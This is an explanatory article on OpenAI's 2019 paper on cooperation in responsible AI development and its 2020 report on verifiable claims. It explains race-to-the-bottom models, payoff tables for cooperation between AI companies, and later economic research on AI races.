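# OpenAI's policy research on cooperation and verifiable claims in AI development, 2019–2020

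## OpenAI's policy group and its two papers

In 2019 and 2020, policy researchers at OpenAI published two papers on how AI developers might stay careful while competing, and how they might prove it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that competition could push companies to spend too little on safety, and asked what would make it rational for them to cooperate. Nine months later, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed ten mechanisms to help developers support their claims with evidence that outsiders can check.

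### OpenAI in 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and on 11 March of that year they announced a new company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. It was a hybrid. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling, which OpenAI (2019) set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the ceiling would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. (The arrangement has since changed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation.)

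Around 100 people worked at the new company, in three groups. One worked on making AI systems more capable, one on keeping those systems aligned with human values, and one on policy. The company's co-founder Greg Brockman had told a committee of the US Congress in 2018 that the policy group's job was to research the social challenges of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and inform policymakers about them (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

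OpenAI set out its principles in a Charter in 2018. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, and made an unusual promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". Case-by-case agreements would settle the details, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". When it took on investors in 2019, OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such a project even if the investors got nothing.

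In the same Charter, though, OpenAI declared that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It was therefore committed to competing near the front of the race, but also to stopping if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first. To keep that second commitment, OpenAI would have to judge the rival's progress and how seriously it took safety, and a rival's press releases are poor evidence for either. The rival would also have to believe that OpenAI would keep its word. And the commitment applies only near the end of the race, while companies can neglect safety at any point before that. These problems gave OpenAI good reason to want to know when competitors can trust each other. Askell and colleagues cited the commitment as an example of a step that a company might take against a harmful race.

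OpenAI still listed the promise in a later post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as one of the things that kept its incentives in order, along with the cap on returns. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a new set of five principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which omitted the promise. Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. But he didn't say what would trigger this collaboration, and an expectation commits the company to much less than the promise did.

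In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, the Euronews journalist Desmarais (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may be right about the company's intentions, but OpenAI had not formally withdrawn anything, and in June 2026 its website still carried the Charter, including the clause. In November 2026 the company turned to a different kind of cooperation when Altman and Brockman proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

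### The people

Jack Clark covered neural networks as a reporter at Bloomberg before he became OpenAI's strategy and communications director. He has that title in *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview from shortly after the 2020 report. He did not co-write the 2019 paper, but he co-wrote the post that introduced it to the public, as well as the 2020 report.

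Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training, was the primary author of the 2019 paper. Miles Brundage worked on both papers and is the first-listed author of the second. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, divided her time between OpenAI and the University of Toronto. She and Clark had already outlined a way to regulate AI that was meant to work even when regulators are slow and know less than the companies they oversee. Gretchen Krueger and four others led the 2020 report. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, also contributed to that report, and Askell and colleagues had cited his forthcoming work on how AI companies could regulate themselves without breaking antitrust law.

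In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, which gave the group a recent case to consider. Altman later called that fear misplaced. Clark and Askell later left for Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI that Clark helped found, and Brundage started an institute for auditing AI companies.

### Three terms from economics

Askell and colleagues took much of their vocabulary from economics, and three of the terms need explaining before the argument makes sense.

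An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on somebody who neither made nor bought the product. Their example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the people in the car, and customers who hear about the fault can buy a different car next time. Bad brakes also endanger pedestrians, who can't put pressure on the company that way. Unless the law makes the company pay for harm to pedestrians, the company will tend to spend too little on preventing that harm. AI systems can also create externalities. When a court buys software that estimates how risky it is to release people before trial, bias in the software hurts the accused rather than the court.

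A first-mover advantage is what a company gains by reaching the market before its competitors. It may be able to patent its invention or keep it secret. Its customers may find it inconvenient to switch to a rival, and it can buy hardware and data and hire talented staff while they are still available. These advantages aren't guaranteed, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledged studies that found it is often better to enter late, so they presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, where being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

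A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each party believes it is in its own interest not to. Some of these problems benefit the public. In a price war, for example, the shops would all earn more if they all kept prices up, but each has a reason to undercut the others, so customers pay less. Other collective action problems, such as pollution, harm the public too. Askell and colleagues feared that AI safety could become a problem of this second kind, with systems riskier than either the public or the companies themselves would like.

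Askell and colleagues adapted their definition from the political theorist Jon Elster. In his version, each party does better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". They replaced that phrase with "given what we expect others will do". Under Elster's definition, in a one-off encounter, learning that a rival will behave well gives a company no reason to do the same, since it would gain by cheating either way. Under theirs, a company may be cutting corners only because it expects others to, and good evidence that they won't could change its mind.

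In *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*, the OpenAI post published with the paper on 10 July 2019, Askell, Brundage and Clark explained that developers cooperate by taking appropriate safety precautions while still competing in everything else. Developers are more likely to do so if they are confident that their competitors will do the same. To build that confidence, the three suggested, companies could be open about the resources they put into safety, publicly commit to a high standard, and work together on benchmarks. One of the paper's four strategies was to open more of AI development to outside oversight.

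But openness only helps if others can tell whether what they're seeing is true. Askell and colleagues admitted that their model assumed each company perfectly understands what the other does and says, when in reality it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. The 2020 report is partly an attempt to address that problem. Brundage and colleagues copied their definition of responsible AI development word for word from the earlier paper, and cited it when they warned that claims nobody can verify could start or worsen a "race to the bottom", in which developers give up safety for a competitive edge.

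*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* was also written for readers who don't develop AI. The four questions that introduce it come from a user worried about privacy, a regulator tracing the cause of a self-driving car accident, an academic without the computers to test what industry says, and a developer who wants to know whether its competitors are cutting corners.

### From a workshop on trust to a report on claims

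The two projects developed side by side. The 2020 report goes back to a workshop held in San Francisco in April 2019, three months before the cooperation paper came out. All three of the cooperation paper's authors attended the workshop.

The workshop was about trust in AI development, broadly defined. The organizers had written a white paper beforehand on the dimensions of trust, and they invited experts in those dimensions from universities, industry labs and civil society organizations. The report's appendix lists 35 attendees. One was Jingying Yang of the Partnership on AI, an organization that supports collaboration on AI across sectors. She helped host the event and later helped bring in more contributors, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development*.

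Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some groups were missing or under-represented among the participants. Fewer than a third were women, and none belonged to trans or non-binary communities. People of color, especially women of color, were under-represented, even though many of them had relevant expertise. Brundage and colleagues also wanted more people from low-income communities and with disabilities, and a wider range of countries, politics, philosophies and religions.

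Some of the attendees joined the writing, and the lead authors then recruited others with complementary expertise. Most of the listed authors joined at this later stage. Only 14 of the 35 attendees are listed as authors, and only two of the five lead authors, Brundage and Shahar Avin, are on the attendance list.

External reviewers commented on drafts, and the authors kept narrowing the report's scope to avoid overreach and "stay in our lane". The biggest change was from trust in general to verifiable claims, statements that are precise enough to be false and for which someone can produce evidence. The title still includes the word "trustworthy", but the authors conceded that a developer's trustworthiness also depends on its values, on whether it involves the communities its systems affect, and on what recourse it gives to people it harms. The report mostly leaves those matters aside, though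 some of the people missing from the workshop would probably have wanted to start with them.

The authors drafted the report in what they called a semi-modular way. Experts wrote the parts on mechanisms they knew, and revised them as comments came in and the report's overall framing changed. The authors concentrated on mechanisms in which they had expertise and for which the workshop had identified concrete next steps, so the report's ten mechanisms were not chosen by systematic comparison, and the authors expected others to find more. Outside experts checked particular portions for clarity and accuracy, but the report as a whole was never formally peer reviewed.

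The report's title page lists 59 names and 30 numbered affiliations. These represent slightly fewer than 30 independent organizations, since Google Brain and Google Research are numbered separately. Ten of the 59 people gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and an eleventh, Jasmine Wang, had worked there for part of the project.

The author list deserves less weight than its length suggests. To qualify as an author, a person had to contribute substantive ideas or work, which could mean reviewing a single section, and a footnote warns that authorship does not imply endorsement of every part. The exceptions are the five lead authors: Brundage and Krueger at OpenAI, Avin and Haydn Belfield at two research centres in Cambridge, and Wang, by then at the Montreal institute Mila and McGill University. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, contributed to the paper but did not necessarily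 support all ten recommendations.

OpenAI announced that it would be looking to adopt several of the mechanisms but did not name them. Clark said in his interview with Weights & Biases that the goal was to have organizations try some of them over the next year or two, and that OpenAI would attempt "at least a couple".

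## Why competition might lower spending on safety

Askell and colleagues started from the reasons any company has to make a safe product, then argued that those reasons are weaker for AI and that competition weakens them further. For simplicity, they mostly treated companies as if they cared only about profit, though they recognized that the people in companies also care what their products do to others. Because those other motives nearly always favor safety, a company that cares only about profit is close to the worst case.

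### Ordinary incentives and their gaps

Responsible development takes money and time. A company has to collect and curate data, test the system, study its likely social effects and sometimes do new research to find out whether the system is reliable. The company may also have to accept a worse product, such as a self-driving car with a lower top speed, or turn down a profitable one, such as a facial recognition system that would undermine civil liberties.

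Askell and colleagues gave three reasons why companies in most industries spend money on safety: market forces, liability law and regulation. Customers avoid products they know are dangerous, or pay less for them, and a company that hopes to sell to the same people for years has a reputation to protect. If a product injures someone, a court can make the company pay. Regulators can fine companies that neglect safety or forbid them to sell the product. If markets worked perfectly and everyone knew the risks, companies would spend the right amount on safety.

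Market pressure only improves safety if buyers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Ordinary consumers can't inspect aviation software, and they will have the same trouble with a complex machine learning model, whose decisions even specialists find hard to explain. Waiting to see which systems fail would expose people to the failures, and it is a very bad strategy if the first failure could be catastrophic or irreversible.

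The company may not know the risks either. Nobody can test every possible input to a large neural network, so an overconfident company may spend too little on safety in good faith. A regulator with the same poor information may write rules that are too strict or too loose.

Liability law should help when the harm falls on people who never bought the product, but future generations can't sue, and a court needs somebody to hold responsible. If widespread use of AI slowly erodes people's trust in what they read online, no single company has caused it. Even when one company is clearly responsible for a disaster, the damage might exceed what the company and its insurer could pay. A company can't lose more than it has, so it has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that point.

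That leaves regulation, which is hard to get right. Regulators would need to understand the technology in detail. AI companies can also relocate fairly easily, so countries might compete to offer the most relaxed rules. Rules that arrive slowly may be useless against systems that act faster than people can, such as the automated trading programs that have already caused market crashes. Bad rules can discourage innovation and even make the public less safe.

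The last gap is more speculative. Customers and courts mostly react after something has gone wrong, which may be too late if AI progress comes in sudden leaps. Askell and colleagues imagined a company whose tools for cyberattack and defense were more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. Such a company would have little need for customer feedback, and a court might struggle to enforce a judgment against it. If such leaps are possible, companies have to put safety measures in place before the system exists. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on sudden leaps.

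### How one cut leads to another

A company that was certain to be first would still invest in safety to the extent that its customers, the courts and regulators gave it reason to. Speed becomes more valuable when several companies are building similar systems and first place is worth more than second, and second more than third. A company that puts each dollar where it expects the best return will then move some of its money from safety to speed, provided that safety work adds less to speed than the alternatives do.

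A company that spends less on safety improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals'. The rivals can recover by cutting safety too. Once everyone has done so, the companies are in roughly the same order as before, but all of them are building riskier systems. Askell and colleagues thought the cuts could continue until winning was barely worth it. They added in a footnote that a company might even release a system it considers worse than nothing, because it expects a rival's system to be worse still.

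Drug companies also gain by getting to market early, but they don't race like this. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Companies may still race to the bottom, but the "bottom" is at a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. Askell and colleagues did not test this explanation by comparing industries, and they admitted that there could be others. A big technical lead may not be the best goal in a technology race, or something else may make cutting safety unattractive. If so, AI companies might be less inclined to race than the argument suggests, even without new rules.

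Customers benefit when companies compete on price, which is why antitrust law forbids price fixing. The argument about safety is not an objection to competition in general.

### A small model of the race

Askell and colleagues relied on a mathematical model from the University of Oxford for the idea that each cut in safety spending prompts the next. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

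A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, so a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

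Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and there are no disasters, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60%. Although its AI now fails one time in ten, its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team's falls to about 0.40, which gives it good reason to lower its safety too.

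Teams stop cutting safety when a further small cut would lose them as much as it gains. Suppose both teams are at safety level *s* and one lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε, and each extra win is worth *s*, so it gains ε*s*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, so it loses ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Each team still wins half the time, as it did under total safety, but the chance of disaster is now 50% and each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

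With *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), or 1 if that number is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their equations give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone's capability is public |
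|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these examples a third team makes it more dangerous. (An extra team can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and they are less likely to win against more rivals.) Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust between teams, agreeing on common aims, and merging projects.

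Surprisingly, the risk of disaster rises when the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose everyone knows that the two teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, with *e* = 1. The leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level the other team could overtake it and still have some chance of a working AI. The leader then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. The closer the two teams' capabilities are, the lower the safety level the leader chooses.

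Even in this model, a race to the bottom isn't inevitable. Two ignorant teams at maximum enmity take no risks once µ reaches 2. Nobody knows what µ or *e* would be for the real AI industry, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model does show that the argument is coherent, because sensible teams can choose to enter a dangerous race that leaves all of them worse off. But it greatly simplifies the race by assuming that the smallest lead guarantees victory, that only the winner's AI can do harm, and that each team makes its choice once.

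### Does it pay to be first?

Companies have little reason to race unless being first brings some advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that late entrants often do better, and that AI companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as firms do in many other industries that depend on research. Such races tend to leave one company far in front, and a company with a wide lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. The argument that competition could lower spending on safety therefore applies to these races only while several companies are still fighting for the lead and being ahead is worth at least a moderate amount.

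In a model published the same month as the 2019 paper, whether developers ignore safety depends heavily on how close they are to the end of the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated AI developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. Developers collect a small reward for each step and a huge prize for the last one. Those who ignore safety move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. When the prize is close, most developers end up ignoring safety unless the risk of a setback is high. When it is very far away, the small rewards matter more and careful developers usually do better. Han and colleagues also found that in some distant races, developers are more careful than is good for them.

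More recent work on the AI market gives some support to the assumption that early movers gain an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several reasons. Early users supply data that improves the product, a company with better models can use them to develop the next ones faster, and people find it costly to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. But the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. It described the market as highly oligopolistic but found that the leading firms were still under pressure. Early leaders have evidently not locked everyone else out, so being first may be worth less than the pessimistic case assumes. However, this also leaves more rivals in the race, which increases the danger in most of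 these models of competition.

Choi and colleagues also worked out what happens when waiting has advantages. Two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or to test it privately and release it later. The first to release gains a larger share of the market, but everyone learns from its experience whether the technology is safe. At moderate levels of risk both firms may release too early, as Askell and colleagues feared. At higher levels, if private tests aren't very informative, fewer firms may release early than the two would have chosen together, because each hopes the other will go first and show whether the technology is safe. At still higher levels neither releases early, and competition makes no difference. Early release is more likely when the firms' systems are similar, because a firm whose system is safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, and has more to gain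 by releasing first.

### Does danger slow the race down?

In Han and colleagues' model, developers become cautious if the risk of a setback, *p*, is high enough. Suppose the prize is close and ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If everyone ignores safety, the prize arrives 1.5 times as quickly, but each developer keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. They all do better than if everyone had been careful as long as 1.5 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, which means *p* is below about 33%. Above that, they would all do better if everyone were careful, but individual developers go on ignoring safety until *p* reaches about 78%, because a developer that ignores safety while its rival is careful takes the whole prize.

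Han and colleagues concluded that regulation helps only when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Below 33% it would hold back useful progress, and above 78% developers are careful without it. But they measured welfare by the average benefit to developers, which leaves out harm to the public, a central part of Askell and colleagues' argument. If that harm were counted, caution would be worthwhile at risks well below 33%.

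The danger of AGI may also fail to deter firms from racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry devotes more of it to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Askell and colleagues described a very similar situation in a footnote, where the winner would rather that nobody had built the system.

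*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, even more bleakly, that competitors deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe might be. The logic is similar to Dziuda's. A competitor whose rival is going ahead anyway faces the catastrophe whatever it does, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision.

That reasoning depends heavily on the "anyway", an assumption that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees what the other is doing. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, which progresses at a steady rate. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold their pace to that of safety research out of self-interest alone. In between,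 both outcomes are possible. If one firm slows down, its rival may do the same, because it also wants to avoid the disaster.

This makes a race to the bottom look less certain than it did in 2013, but harm to outsiders is still a problem. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model worry only about losing their own profits, and a risk too small to restrain them may still be much larger than the public would accept.

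Making the technology safer isn't guaranteed to help either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied countries that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If a powerful version of the technology becomes somewhat safer, a country that had been holding it back may decide to use it, and the total risk can go up. Stafford and colleagues also found that close races are the most dangerous when rivals are only moderately hostile, which fits the usual view that Askell and colleagues shared, but not when rivals are bitter enemies. In that case, a capable country that is slightly behind may take desperate risks to catch up, and the danger falls once it catches up.

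### Does it help to know more about rivals?

The 2019 paper recommended more openness between companies. If, as Armstrong and colleagues found, rivals take more risks when they know more about each other, that openness could make AI development less safe.

Later work suggests that the finding depends on how decisive a small lead is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) let luck play a part, so a small lead improves a country's chances without guaranteeing victory. Countries that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead almost decides the race. AI development involves a good deal of luck, so public knowledge is probably safer there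 too.

What companies know about each other also matters. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how capable their rivals are but choose only once, so they can't answer a rival's restraint with their own. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the important information is whether a rival has stopped. If each firm sees this at once and both know that the other is rational, they always stop by a certain point, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the gain from going on. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to respond in time. But when firms only partly trust each other, finding out faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, finds that firms have more trouble holding back when they can hide their latest systems for a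 while, since a firm can use that time to build up a lead.

For the 2019 paper's purposes, evidence about what a rival is doing is more useful than a ranking of who is ahead. A company that learns only that its competitor is close behind has a reason to hurry. If it also learns that the competitor has slowed down to test its system, it can do the same with less risk of being overtaken.

### The trouble with the word "race"

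Some researchers think that people should be more careful about describing AI development as a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge have argued that such talk is harmful because it can encourage a race. Although Askell and colleagues wrote about races to the bottom, they similarly warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling and add to the problem the researchers were trying to solve.

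The objection has some force under the definition of a collective action problem in OpenAI's research. In that definition, what a company does depends on what it expects others to do, so anything that persuades companies that their rivals are racing gives them a reason to race. The same belief also supports national competition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to reach AGI before anyone else. It identifies the assumptions behind that view, including that somebody else is already racing or probably will.

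The newer models give an idea of when talk about a race could affect whether companies race. Choi and colleagues found cases in which two firms release too early only out of "fear of missing out". Each would have waited if it had expected the other to wait. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and restraint are both possible in a middle range of risk. In situations like these, loose talk of a race could start one, and credible evidence of restraint could prevent it. But in other cases each firm would do better to race even if it expected its rival to hold back. Gentler language won't help there, and preventing a race would require changing what the companies stand to gain or lose.

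## The cooperation game and its five factors

To work out when it is rational for a company to be careful, Askell and colleagues used one of the simplest tools in game theory, a table of two companies with two choices each. A company "cooperates" if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and "defects" if it doesn't. The letters stand for what one of the companies expects to gain in each case:

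| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| The company cooperates | *a* | *b* |
| The company defects | *c* | *d* |

Being the only careful company is worth *b*, for example, and cutting corners while the rival is careful is worth *c*. The rival has four values of its own, which may differ. All of these are expected values, so they depend on what a company believes and can change with new evidence.

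The company can't be sure what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it is rational for it to cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The left side is what the company expects from cooperating, and the right side is what it expects from defecting. The two companies have a collective action problem if both find it irrational to cooperate even though *a* is greater than *d* for each of them.

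Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make cooperation more attractive. Each is a change in one of the five letters:

- High trust (*p* goes up): the company is more confident that its rival will cooperate.
- Shared upside (*a* goes up): the company gains more if both are careful.
- Low exposure (*b* goes up): the company loses less by being careful alone.
- Low advantage (*c* goes down): the company gains less by cutting corners while its rival is careful.
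- Shared downside (*d* goes down): the company does worse if both cut corners.

(A footnote in the paper swaps *b* and *c* for the first company, which contradicts both the main text and the rule.)

Under the rule, which factors matter most depends on how much the companies already trust each other. The company receives *a* or *c* only if its rival cooperates, and *b* or *d* only if its rival defects. When *p* is 0.2, adding a point to *b* therefore helps cooperation four times as much as adding a point to *a*. If companies deeply distrust each other, protecting the careful one from loss is more useful than promising both a bigger reward.

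### How much trust is enough

Askell and colleagues wrote that a company has a minimum level of trust at which it will cooperate, and that this level generally depends on the payoffs. They didn't give a formula, but their rule can be rearranged into one. By cooperating, the company gains *a* − *c* if its rival cooperates too, and loses *d* − *b* if its rival defects. When *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, the company should cooperate if *p* is above

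*p*\* = (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

Suppose *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 12 and *d* = 4. If the rival cooperates, the company gets 12 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. If the rival defects, the company gets 4 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. It should therefore defect whatever it expects its rival to do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both companies defect and get 4 each, although they could have had 10 each by cooperating. Trust alone can't help, because even a company that is certain its rival will cooperate gains 2 points by defecting.

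In the next table, the payoffs change one at a time, and the changes accumulate. The numbers are invented, but Askell and colleagues linked each kind of measure to the factor listed beside it.

| Factor | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Trust needed (*p*\*) | A measure that could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | No level is enough | |
| Low advantage | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2/3 | A fine for neglecting safety |
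| Low exposure | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1/2 | Joint research that makes safety cheaper |
| Shared upside | 12 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1/3 | Joint projects in areas such as health |
| Shared downside | 12 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1/5 | Research on what a careless race would cost the companies |

The remaining factor, high trust, raises *p* without changing the threshold. A company could earn more trust by explaining its decisions about releasing systems or letting outsiders visit its lab.

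The fine turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each wants to hunt the stag only if the other will. Similarly, once *c* has fallen to 8, each company wants to be careful if it is confident enough that its rival will be. Trust is now useful, but mutual defection is still stable. In simulations of a one-off Stag Hunt in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairs of players learned to hunt the stag, but pairs of AI agents always ended up hunting the hare.

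Without the fine in this example, *c* would still be 12, and the other three changes together would never make cooperating better than defecting. The table understates the effect of a fine, because in it the company pays only if its rival was careful. A regulator would normally fine a careless company whatever its rival did, so *d* would fall as well. If the fine took 4 points off both *c* and *d* at the start, any trust at all would be enough.

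More trust can also make cooperation less likely. In a game of Chicken, a race between two careless companies would be so disastrous that each would rather be careful alone than join in, but each would most like to cut corners while the other is careful. With *a* = 10, *b* = 4, *c* = 12 and *d* = 0, a company cooperates only if *p* is below 2/3, because above that it expects to gain more by cutting corners. In footnotes, Askell and colleagues excluded such games from their claims about trust. Their recommendations on openness therefore need some care, since learning that a rival is cautious could occasionally lead a company to cut corners.

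Mutual caution may also produce more total value than mutual carelessness but leave one company worse off. If mutual caution gives one company 10 points and the other 3, while mutual carelessness gives them 4 each, the second company has no reason to agree. The first could give it 2 points to cooperate, and both would then do better than under mutual carelessness. Askell and colleagues noted that cooperation is more likely if companies can bargain in this way, and that agreements to share the gains from AI could reduce the problem.

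### Trust spirals

The five factors affect one another. If both companies know about a fine, each has a reason to be careful and to expect its rival to be careful. Better incentives therefore increase trust, which makes cooperation more attractive.

This can start a virtuous cycle. Suppose two companies will each cooperate only if they are at least 50% sure the other will, but they are only 45% sure, so both cut corners. Then one of them takes a chance, invests in safety and lets outsiders inspect the work. If its rival's confidence rises to 55%, the rival has reason to cooperate too, which gives the first company a reason to continue.

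Distrust can also reinforce itself. A company may mistake a rival's accident for carelessness and cut its own safety budget in response, and the rival may then do the same. Askell and colleagues therefore saw value in some forgiveness, so that a single mistake doesn't destroy the trust between companies.

There is some experimental evidence for such cycles. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a simple AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being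 the last.

Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Those who started with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later. A vicious cycle would produce both patterns, but the evidence is tentative. Fernández Domingos and Han found the patterns in an exploratory analysis, after the data had failed to support the hypotheses they registered in advance. Their players were also individuals in a short game, with far less at stake than an AI company.

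One of the failed hypotheses fits poorly with the theory of the five factors. A greater risk of a setback makes unsafe development less valuable whatever the opponent does, so it should reduce both *c* and *d* and encourage caution. But players whose risk could reach 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those whose risk could reach only 60%. Companies may calculate more carefully than these players did, but the result is a reason not to assume that a higher penalty will change behavior.

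### Playing more than once

Companies make decisions about safety repeatedly, which Askell and colleagues argued generally makes cooperation easier. A company can reward a careful rival by being careful in the next round, and punish a careless one by cutting corners. They therefore thought their one-off game was more likely to make readers too pessimistic about cooperation than too optimistic.

The original Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this works. Suppose there is a 50% chance of another round after each one, and that a company has two options. It can defect every time, or it can cooperate until its rival defects and then defect forever. Over the whole game, the companies can expect the following totals:

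| | The rival cooperates until betrayed | The rival always defects |
|---|---|---|
| The company cooperates until betrayed | 20 | 4 |
| The company always defects | 16 | 8 |

This is a Stag Hunt, and the company should cooperate if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too. Repetition has made cooperation possible without a fine. Askell and colleagues wrote in a footnote that a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may be more like a Stag Hunt.

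Soon after the paper came out, a reviewer named Nicholas wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research edited by Rohin Shah, criticizing its reliance on a one-off game. He thought the game was very simple compared with the interactions it was meant to represent, and hoped future work would study whether repeated games lead to different recommendations. This criticism is fair, although the paper partly answers it. Askell and colleagues explained why repetition should help, but did not work out how often companies would need to interact or how quickly they would need to discover cheating.

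With the payoffs above, even two companies that fully trust each other at the start can keep cooperating only if the chance of another round is at least 25%. Below that, the threat of future punishment is too weak to sustain cooperation. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that if AI progress is very fast, development may be more like a one-off game than a repeated one, in which case their reassurance that pessimism about cooperation is undue no longer applies.

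Slow detection has a similar effect. If a company can cheat for two rounds before its rival notices, the chance of another round has to be at least 50% for cooperation to hold. If it can cheat for five, the chance has to be about 76%. A commenter on the newsletter pointed out that a repeated game in which nobody ever learns what the others did is the same as a one-off game, and proposed transparency as a sixth factor. Askell and colleagues had treated transparency as a way to build trust, but in a repeated game it also makes punishment possible.

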